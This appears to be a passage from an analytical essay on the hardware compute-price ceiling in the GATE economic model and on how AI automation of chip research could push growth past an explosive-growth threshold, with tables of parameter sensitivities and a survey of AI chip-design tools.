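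Chips sold in 2026 are not much closer to the limit. Nvidia's figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips imply 1.6 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, about 180-fold below the limit. For 4-bit operations they imply 1.4 × 10^13, about 340-fold below the limit for that format. The chips alone are somewhat more efficient, because the 100 megawatts also power the rest of the site. Nvidia has put most of its recent effort into short formats. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation in 4-bit and 8-bit operations but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit ones.

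The remaining 180-fold gain in energy efficiency will take about 15 years if efficiency keeps improving at 40% a year, or about 22 years if it doubles every three years. Either way, a model that runs to mid-century needs to include the limit.

### From joules to dollars

*GATE* converts this limit into H_max using a method from Davidson's 2023 report. The method assumes that the price of electricity falls from ten cents to one cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules. At 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, that is enough energy for about 10^24 operations. Spread over a ten-year chip life, this gives 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar.

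This calculation leaves out the price of the chip, so H_max is what a dollar would buy if electricity were the only cost. Getting from today's H to H_max therefore takes four steps, and improving energy efficiency is only one of them.

| Step | Gain | H after the step |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at its purchase price, 16-bit operations | None | 10^18 |
| Chips become free, leaving ten years of electricity at ten cents | 5-fold | 5 × 10^18 |
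| Electricity falls to one cent | 10-fold | 5 × 10^19 |
| Energy efficiency reaches the CMOS limit | 207-fold | 10^22 |
| Operations switch from 16 to 4 bits | 16-fold | 1.7 × 10^23, rounded to 10^23 |

The last step is probably a mistake. *GATE* mentions the 16-bit limit but multiplies by the 4-bit one, even though its starting value uses the H100's 16-bit speed. Using 16 bits throughout lowers the ceiling to about 10^22, which is a tenth of the default but still well within *GATE*'s range of 10^21 to 10^25.

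The 27.5% growth rate matches a trend measured at a fixed 32 bits, which excludes any gain from switching to shorter numbers. AI developers are making that switch, which could justify the 4-bit figure, but then the growth rate should include the gain too.

The ten-year life is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, in which 30% of computing capacity disappears each year, implying an average life of 3.3 years. A chip that lasts a third as long uses a third as much electricity over its life, so the same method would give a ceiling three times as high.

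### How the ceiling slows growth

*GATE* multiplies the growth rate from the hardware equation by a damping term:

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H at the start)

The term is 1 at the start and 0 at the ceiling. In between, growth is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling.

On a log scale, the halfway point between 10^18 and 10^23 is 10^20.5, where H has risen 316-fold. The damping term halves H's growth rate at that point. Diminishing returns alone, at constant research effort, would multiply the growth rate by 316^(−0.077), or 0.64. Together, the two effects reduce it from 27.5% to 8.8% a year. With the ceiling, H rises about 47-fold over twenty years of flat spending, compared with the 98-fold rise calculated earlier without it.

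So at *GATE*'s defaults, the ceiling affects the path more than β does, but this depends on β being small. If β were 0.2, the value from Moore's law, diminishing returns alone would cut growth at the halfway point by 68%.

The next table shows the effect of the ceiling by itself. It assumes that research spending rises fast enough to keep growth at 27.5% before damping.

| H_max | Rise in H after 20 years | Rise in H after 40 years |
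|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 44-fold | 250-fold |
| 10^22 | 63-fold | 610-fold |
| 10^23 | 79-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 10^25 | 110-fold | 2,900-fold |
| 10^27 | 130-fold | 5,100-fold |
| None | 240-fold | 60,000-fold |

Moving the ceiling from 10^23 to 10^22 lowers H after twenty years by only a fifth, so the confusion over number formats has little effect on a forecast of that length. Including a ceiling at all has a much larger effect, because the damping begins on the first day. Even a ceiling of 10^25, ten million times the starting value, removes more than half of the twenty-year gain.

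Engineers could instead keep up the old pace until transistors cannot shrink any further, and then stop fairly abruptly. At an undamped 27.5%, H would reach 10^23 in 42 years, but with damping it would be about 70 times lower at that date. *GATE* offers the damping term for robustness checks and cites no evidence for its shape.

Adding a ceiling to a β estimated without one also counts part of the historical rise in difficulty twice. If the damping term is right, it must have applied in the past too, when gains came more easily because chips were further from the limit. Applying the same formula to the data from 1971 to 2014 lowers the β that Bloom and colleagues found from 0.19 to about 0.14.

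The ceiling also changes the returns to research. With the damping term, the growth in H that each percentage point of growth in effort can sustain at a given moment is

r = λ / (β + 1 / ln(H_max / H))

With *GATE*'s values for research labour (λ = 0.4 and β = 0.077), r is 5.2 if there is no ceiling. With a ceiling, r starts at 2.4 and falls to 1.6 at the halfway point and 0.8 when one order of magnitude remains. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts that returns will fall as chips approach physical limits, but says that doubling research would probably still more than double computation per dollar.

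### Computing beyond CMOS

Ho and colleagues' limit does not cover analog or optical computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, or reversible computing, which recovers most of the energy stored in a transistor instead of turning it into heat as an ordinary chip does. A large advance in any of these could raise the limit.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that about two orders of magnitude of progress remain in the current paradigm, and about six if chips approach Landauer's limit. A chip at that limit would perform 3 × 10^19 8-bit operations per joule if each operation erased around ten bits. *GATE*'s method would then give an H_max of about 10^27, a hundred times the top of *GATE*'s range for that parameter.

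That figure looks too high as a forecast. It includes no extra energy for reliability and assumes that the operation erases almost no bits beyond those it must. It is also 27 times higher than even the most favourable transistor estimate from Ho and colleagues, which is for numbers with fewer bits.

Reversible computing could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, which applies only when a chip erases information, but the practical obstacles are considerable. Designers would have to rework circuits so that signals arrive at the right moments. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a commentary on the future of chips, adds that error correction gets harder and that no real device is perfectly reversible. It predicts that the technology will be most useful in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove. The commentary favours optical computing because light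 can carry many signals at once, so components that cost ten times more might still pay for themselves.

Some of these technologies are already on sale, but mostly in uses that don't change the limit. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists a network switch with built-in optics, which moves data between machines and does none of the arithmetic. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes chips from companies such as Groq, Cerebras and d-Matrix that keep data closer to the circuits that use it. This saves energy on moving data, but Ho and colleagues had already left most of that energy out of their estimate. Such designs could therefore bring chips closer to the estimated limit without raising it.

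### Costs that may bind first

*GATE* takes its list of fundamental limits from *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), which covers energy, manufacturing, physical space, algorithms, and the effort of designing and checking chips. Of these, only energy enters H_max. *GATE* acknowledges that another bottleneck could bind first and gives this as a reason for its wide range.

Manufacturing cost is the most obvious candidate. Better energy efficiency does little to lower the total cost of computing while chips cost much more than the electricity they use. If chips at the limit still cost five times as much as the electricity they use over ten years, as an H100 does at today's prices, the ceiling would be a sixth as high. But much of a chip's price is profit. Ho and colleagues point out that power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of making the hardware, so energy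 would matter sooner if competition pushed prices down.

The energy estimate leaves out most data movement. Ho and colleagues wanted an upper bound, so they counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. In current hardware, reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, while a whole 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10^-13. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 530 operations. If memory didn't improve, fetching a 4-bit number would use as much energy as about 94,000 operations at the CMOS limit. A chip could approach the limit only if it used each fetched number in a very large number of operations, or if memory became far more efficient.

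The memory wall also remains. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, notes that running many calculations in parallel can hide the delay in fetching data but cannot overcome limits on bandwidth, the amount of data memory delivers per second. Rubin's memory bandwidth is about 2.8 times that of its predecessor, according to SemiAnalysis, less than the 3.5-fold gain in short-format arithmetic.

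Transistors may stop shrinking long before they reach the sizes at the favourable end of the estimate. An industry roadmap from 2022 projected that the spacing between them would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, while the estimate's shortest wire lengths are based on a spacing of 2.5 nanometres. Epoch AI's earlier *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that miniaturization would end by the time key dimensions reached 0.7 nanometres, little more than the width of silicon's repeating crystal unit.

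For a forecast of the next twenty or thirty years, these costs deserve more weight than the possibility of reversible computing. They already affect the chips that companies buy, whereas reversible computing would have to overtake an industry that has been improving its products for half a century. A modeller who wants a ceiling for that period has good reason to try values below 10^23 and much less reason to try 10^27.

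### The cap on total compute

H_max limits the compute a dollar can buy, but a rich enough economy could still buy any amount. *GATE* therefore adds a separate cap, because computing produces heat and the Earth can shed only so much without warming. If Q is the compute stock, the usable part is

Q / (1 + Q / C_L)

where C_L is 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. When the stock equals C_L, only half of it is usable. *GATE* gets this figure by multiplying the 4-bit CMOS limit by 5 × 10^22 joules a year, which is 1% of the heat the Earth gives off and 100 times humanity's present energy use.

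The default cap is too high to affect most simulations. Even at an H of 10^23, buying that much compute would cost $2,000 trillion before adjustment costs, almost twenty years of current world output. Users can lower the cap to 8.6 × 10^34, which corresponds to today's energy use and a pessimistic view of chip efficiency. Ho and colleagues reach a similar figure, about 10^35 a year, by assuming that all the world's current energy powers 16-bit chips at their central estimate of the efficiency limit. Even without better software, 10^35 would be ten times the 10^34 FLOP of effective training compute at which AI can do every task in *GATE*'s default case.

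The cap could also be too low. In their 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. If computing used 10% to 30% of that energy, it would have several times what *GATE* allows. Solar power in space could supply a billion times more than that on Earth, and chips running there would not heat the Earth.

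## Hardware research and the threshold for explosive growth

How soon chips reach a physical limit depends on how fast research improves them, and AI could do part of that research. Better chips would then run more AI, which could help design still better chips. Davidson and colleagues (2026) work out how much research AI has to do before such loops make growth explosive. This threshold depends heavily on r for hardware.

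The model has three research sectors. Software research makes AI more efficient, hardware research raises H, and general research makes the rest of the economy more productive. A fourth sector produces goods and services, and part of its output goes toward buying chips. In each sector, AI does a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. The amount of AI labour depends on effective compute, so it grows when companies buy more chips or when chips or software improve.

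### What an extra 1% of AI labour brings back

Suppose the economy gets 1% more AI labour, and AI does a share f_Y of the production tasks that workers used to do. Output then rises by f_Y percent in the long run, once the economy has built enough ordinary capital to match. If chips take a constant share of output, the compute stock also rises by f_Y percent.

In hardware research, AI does a share f_H of the work, so research effort rises by f_H percent. With returns of r_H, a dollar of chips eventually buys f_H × r_H percent more compute. Software research works the same way and adds f_S × r_S percent.

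General research has a less direct effect. It raises productivity by f_A × r_A percent, and the extra output pays for more buildings and machines, which raise output again. This reinvestment multiplies the initial gain by 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income and 1 − α is labour's.

Growth is explosive if the four effects together return more than the original 1%:

f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / (1 − α) > 1

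If the sum is 0.5, the first 1% brings another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. The total gain approaches 2%, and in the long run the economy grows at a steady rate that is higher than it would be without AI. If the sum is above 1, each round is larger than the one before. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, express the same idea in terms of money: growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

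### Where the threshold lies

Davidson and colleagues use returns of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research, with labour earning 60% of income. The table shows what each sector contributes to the sum.

| What AI does | Production | Software | Hardware | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of hardware research only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13.3% of the tasks in every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
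| All software research only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All general research only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

Automating more than 20% of hardware research is enough to cross the threshold for explosive growth, even with no automation elsewhere. Automating all software research, and nothing else, only reaches the threshold. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every area, the threshold is about 13%, and hardware research contributes two thirds of the total needed to reach it.

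The effect on growth is also very uneven. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive. They say automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, but their condition for explosive growth gives a ratio of five. The ratio between hardware research and general research is about nine.

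Because r_H multiplies f_H, any error in estimating r_H from Moore's law moves the threshold. The next table varies r_H and keeps the other values fixed. An r_H of 2.6 comes from counting only Intel's research, 3.6 from allowing for the help that chip designers got from better computers, and 7.3 from the narrow count of the whole industry's research.

| r_H | Hardware research AI must do, with no other automation | Tasks AI must do in every sector | Sum with all software research and 5% of everything else |
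|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 38% | 19% | 1.21 |
| 3.6 | 28% | 16% | 1.26 |
| 5 | 20% | 13% | 1.33 |
| 7.3 | 14% | 10% | 1.44 |

The threshold for hardware alone nearly triples between the highest and lowest estimates, while the threshold for uniform automation only doubles. The last column stays above 1 throughout because software research alone contributes 1.00. That case depends mainly on the returns to software, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, puts at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If they are 0.4, the sum falls to 0.73 even with an r_H of 5, and AI would have to do about 10% of hardware research, twice the assumed share, to reach the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites newer estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If those are right, automating software research alone would be enough to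 reach the threshold.

Another problem with the 20% figure is that the r of 5 includes the return to laboratories and test chips as well as to thinking. Forethought expects the return to thinking alone to be lower, though probably still above 1. If people and equipment each supply half of research effort, AI that does 20% of the people's work supplies only 10% of the effort, so the threshold for hardware alone doubles to 40% of researchers' work.

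### From a threshold to a date

The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but not when. Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy using trends in AI progress, and it reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, as in the last row of the first table. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It ignores bottlenecks between tasks, and they warn that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to get there.

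A stripped-down case shows why the dates vary so much. Suppose only hardware research speeds itself up. Human effort, software and spending on chips all stay flat, and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to H. In the Jones equation, H then becomes infinite after

1 / ((λ × f_H − β) × g_H at the start)

years. The table starts with g_H at 31% a year, compounded continuously, the rate Davidson and colleagues use. Both columns have an r of 5.

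| Share of hardware research AI does | λ = 1, β = 0.2 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | Never |
| 25% | 65 years | 161 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 27 years |
| 100% | 4 years | 10 years |

Going from 25% to 50% automation brings the date forward by more than half a century. The parallelization parameter, λ, matters almost as much. It doesn't affect the threshold if r is held fixed, but a λ of 0.4 makes every date two and a half times as distant. Since λ can't be inferred from Moore's law, the historical record supports the threshold much better than any particular date.

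### Tasks that hold one another back

The threshold assumes that AI can make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues combine tasks using a Cobb-Douglas function, so each 1% increase in AI labour raises hardware research effort by f_H percent, however much AI there already is. If AI did 20% of the tasks, a large enough increase in AI labour could raise research effort a thousandfold while people still did the other 80%. That seems implausible for chips, because if AI produced a million designs a day and people had to test each one in a laboratory, most of the designs would be left waiting for a test.

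Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. They chose this value partly because computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com era to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. At that elasticity, making all of today's software infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, their rough figure for all cognitive work, would raise it by only 18%.

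The same logic applies inside a laboratory. The economist Benjamin Jones (a different Jones from the author of the hardware equation) models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025). Making AI 1% better at its tasks speeds up research by a percentage equal to machines' share of the research budget. When tasks are bottlenecks for one another, this share falls as AI improves, because the money moves to the tasks that people still do. In his model, AI that does a share f of the tasks infinitely well can raise research effort by a factor of at most

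(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

on a fixed budget, where σ is the elasticity between tasks. The table uses an elasticity of 0.3 and an r of 5 for hardware.

| Share of hardware research AI does | Largest possible rise in research effort | Eventual rise in H |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 140-fold |
| 80% | 10-fold | about 100,000-fold |

Automating 20% of hardware research therefore raises H about fivefold in the long run, after which automation has no further effect. That increase in computation per dollar is valuable, but it equals only about six or seven years of progress at the long-run trend. With 80% automation, H would reach *GATE*'s default ceiling, so even severe bottlenecks would not prevent a very large advance.

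Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but reply that AI will keep automating new tasks. In an extension of their model, growth still explodes if AI does this fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* presents this result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion.

If the elasticity σ is low, automation has to spread quickly to keep AI's contribution constant. In a simple version where AI is equally good at every task it can do, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks has to grow at (1 − σ) times the growth rate of AI labour relative to human labour. Suppose AI labour doubles every year, human labour stays flat and AI starts with 20% of the tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, AI's share of tasks has to reach 29% after one year, 74% after five and 97% after ten. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines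 of all kinds went from doing 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 to 81% in 2023. With an elasticity of 0.3, AI's share would have to rise by the same amount in four and a half years. With an elasticity of 0.8, AI would need only 33% of the tasks after five years.

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks in chip research. Jones and Tonetti take their value from studies of capital and labour across the economy, and the value for tasks within a laboratory could be quite different.

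Jones and Tonetti also derive an explosion condition of their own. They have one research sector for the whole economy, with returns of a third, so nothing in their model has returns as high as those in hardware. What varies is how much each new idea improves machines. Growth explodes if

r × (θ_L + θ_K × s / (1 − s)) > 1

where θ_L and θ_K are the percentage gains in the productivity of people and machines from 1% more ideas, and s is capital's long-run share of income. If machines across the economy improve as they have in US private business, the left-hand side is 0.95. If they all improve like computers, it is 2.06.

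The first value is too close to 1 to establish whether the sum crosses the threshold. It assumes that capital's share settles at about 36%, and a share of 38% would push the sum over. However, the formula and parameter values printed in the March 2026 draft give a share of 41%, which implies a sum of about 1.1. The authors label the draft preliminary and say that its numbers may change.

In the private-business simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the computer simulation, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That economy is at twice the threshold and takes about 40 years to explode, whereas Davidson and colleagues get an explosion within six years from a sum of 1.33. The two sums measure different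 things, but most of the 40-year delay comes from the bottlenecks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) says that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Growth is somewhat faster in a later version of the work, reaching 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Their disagreement is about how quickly f will rise, which can't be determined from an elasticity estimated from past data.

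Bottlenecks may also make hardware more important relative to software. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if researchers and compute are poor substitutes, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of compute can raise research effort only up to a limit. Software could then drive an explosion by itself only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, in which case human researchers alone could have caused one. The paper describes that as fairly implausible. More and better chips would raise the limit on research effort, so an economy could still accelerate through hardware even if software research stalled for lack of compute.

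### Ceilings, delays and the cost of chips

The condition treats r_H as a constant, although returns fall as chips approach a physical limit. This simplification matters most for an economy just above the threshold. In the earlier case where AI does 25% of hardware research and λ is 1, H becomes infinite after 65 years. But H reaches *GATE*'s default ceiling, 100,000 times today's level, after 28 years, when its growth rate has risen only from 31% to 55%.

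The threshold also rises as hardware approaches its ceiling. With *GATE*'s damping term, and with β lowered to 0.14 to avoid counting past difficulty twice, r_H starts at 4.4, then falls to 3.2 halfway to the ceiling and 1.7 when one order of magnitude remains. With no other automation, the share of hardware research that AI must do rises from 23% to 31% and then 57%. Growth can therefore pass the threshold, accelerate for years, and later drop below it unless AI takes over more of the research. With a ceiling, hardware progress can't produce an explosion in the strict sense of infinite output. The model describes a period of accelerating growth whose length depends on the distance to the ceiling.

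Construction delays don't change the threshold for explosive growth, but they can greatly change when it occurs. If a factory takes two to five years to build, a six-year simulation has time for perhaps one or two rounds of construction. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that physical constraints on building compute will affect whether and how fast an explosion happens.

The calibration also implies very high spending on chips. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, a share of tasks is also a share of cost. If AI does 13% of the tasks in production and labour's tasks account for 60% of income, about 8% of all income goes to AI. On a balanced growth path, investment in compute would be a similar share of output, or more than $8 trillion a year for the world. Sales of AI chips were about $200 billion in 2025. By this measure, AI has so far automated well under 1% of tasks, far below the 13% in the calibration.

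The six-year date probably depends on even faster investment, since it starts from recent trends. Davidson and colleagues say that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or 3.3-fold growth a year. With H rising 37% a year, spending on chips must grow 2.4-fold a year to sustain this. Starting from $200 billion, it would reach about a third of today's world output after six years. Rapid growth could make the economy rich enough to afford this, but the spending has to come first. If investment levelled off earlier, the compute stock would grow more slowly and the explosion would come later, though the condition would still hold.

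### Better chips and more chips

Forethought distinguishes two kinds of feedback that "AI improving hardware" can refer to. In feedback through chip technology, AI does the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories can make better chips. In feedback through chip production, AI and robots build more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to constructing and running the factories.

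In Davidson and colleagues' model, the technology loop is the hardware term, f_H × r_H, and the production loop works mainly through f_Y, because output pays for chips. If AI and robots did all the work in production, f_Y would be 1 and the economy would reach the threshold without any research. Forethought likewise reasons that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as raw materials don't run short. Any improvement in the robots would push the loop over the threshold.

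| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that full automation leads to acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip and equipment makers | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, and supplying them | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

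The probabilities are Forethought's rough judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation or war. The figure is about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. An r of 5 with full automation would put chip technology at five times the threshold. Forethought still puts the probability at only 65% because it expects returns to thinking alone to be lower, and returns to fall as chips near physical limits.

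Forethought expects AI to take over software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Chip research is harder to automate than software research for three reasons. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced researchers to apprentices and never reaches an AI developer's training data. The tasks are also more varied. Finally, experiments on new manufacturing processes must be run physically, which makes feedback slower and more expensive.

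This order makes the scenario in which AI does only hardware research less plausible. By the time AI can do 20% of that research, it will probably do much more than 20% of software research. For example, with r_S at 1 and half of software research automated, AI would need to do only 10% of hardware research to reach the threshold. The 20% figure is more useful for showing how strongly hardware research affects growth than for forecasting how an explosion might begin.

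### How much chip design AI already does

Engineers have used software to design chips for decades, and machine learning has gradually become part of that software. Google's AlphaChip, first described in 2020, learns by trial and error where to place the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs. Outside researchers have disputed whether it beats conventional placement software, and placement is only one of many steps in designing a chip.

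*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offer AI agents meant to carry out many steps of chip design, with differing claims about how autonomous they are. The agents still rely on older design tools to check their work. Synopsys planned to make its Autopilot platform, which has seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). AI developers are involved too. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) includes OpenAI's Jalapeño chip in a survey of how companies use AI in chipmaking.

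The boldest claims come from companies promoting their own products. In the Tom's Hardware article *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, the start-up's chief product officer says its software cuts design times from months to days. Even if that holds for a whole design, manufacturing the chip would still take months.

凤凰网's *AI会取代芯片工程师？* (2026) ("Will AI replace chip engineers?"), compiled from the American trade site SemiWiki, describes how AI agents can write the code that specifies a chip's logic, build tests for it, trace faults and tune the design. Many of these tasks suit AI because they have a huge number of possible solutions and a computer can check each one. Several agents can test competing explanations of a fault at once and show an engineer only the most convincing.

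The bottleneck then moves to expert review. An agent can produce several versions of a circuit in minutes, but an engineer still reads them one at a time. If review takes a fifth of the working time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, design gets at most five times faster. Engineers can't safely skip the review, because the dangerous designs are almost right and their errors are easy to miss. Even a subtle error in a finished chip may require an expensive new set of masks, whereas a software company can withdraw a faulty update.

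These accounts describe what the tools can do, but none gives a figure for f_H. Design is also only part of hardware research. Much of the progress in Moore's law came from new manufacturing processes, which engineers develop by running wafers through real machines. If design made up half of hardware research, AI would have to do 40% of the design work to reach an f_H of 20%. Tasks that engineers handed to conventional software before 2014 don't count towards that share, because the data Bloom and colleagues used to estimate r already include their effect.
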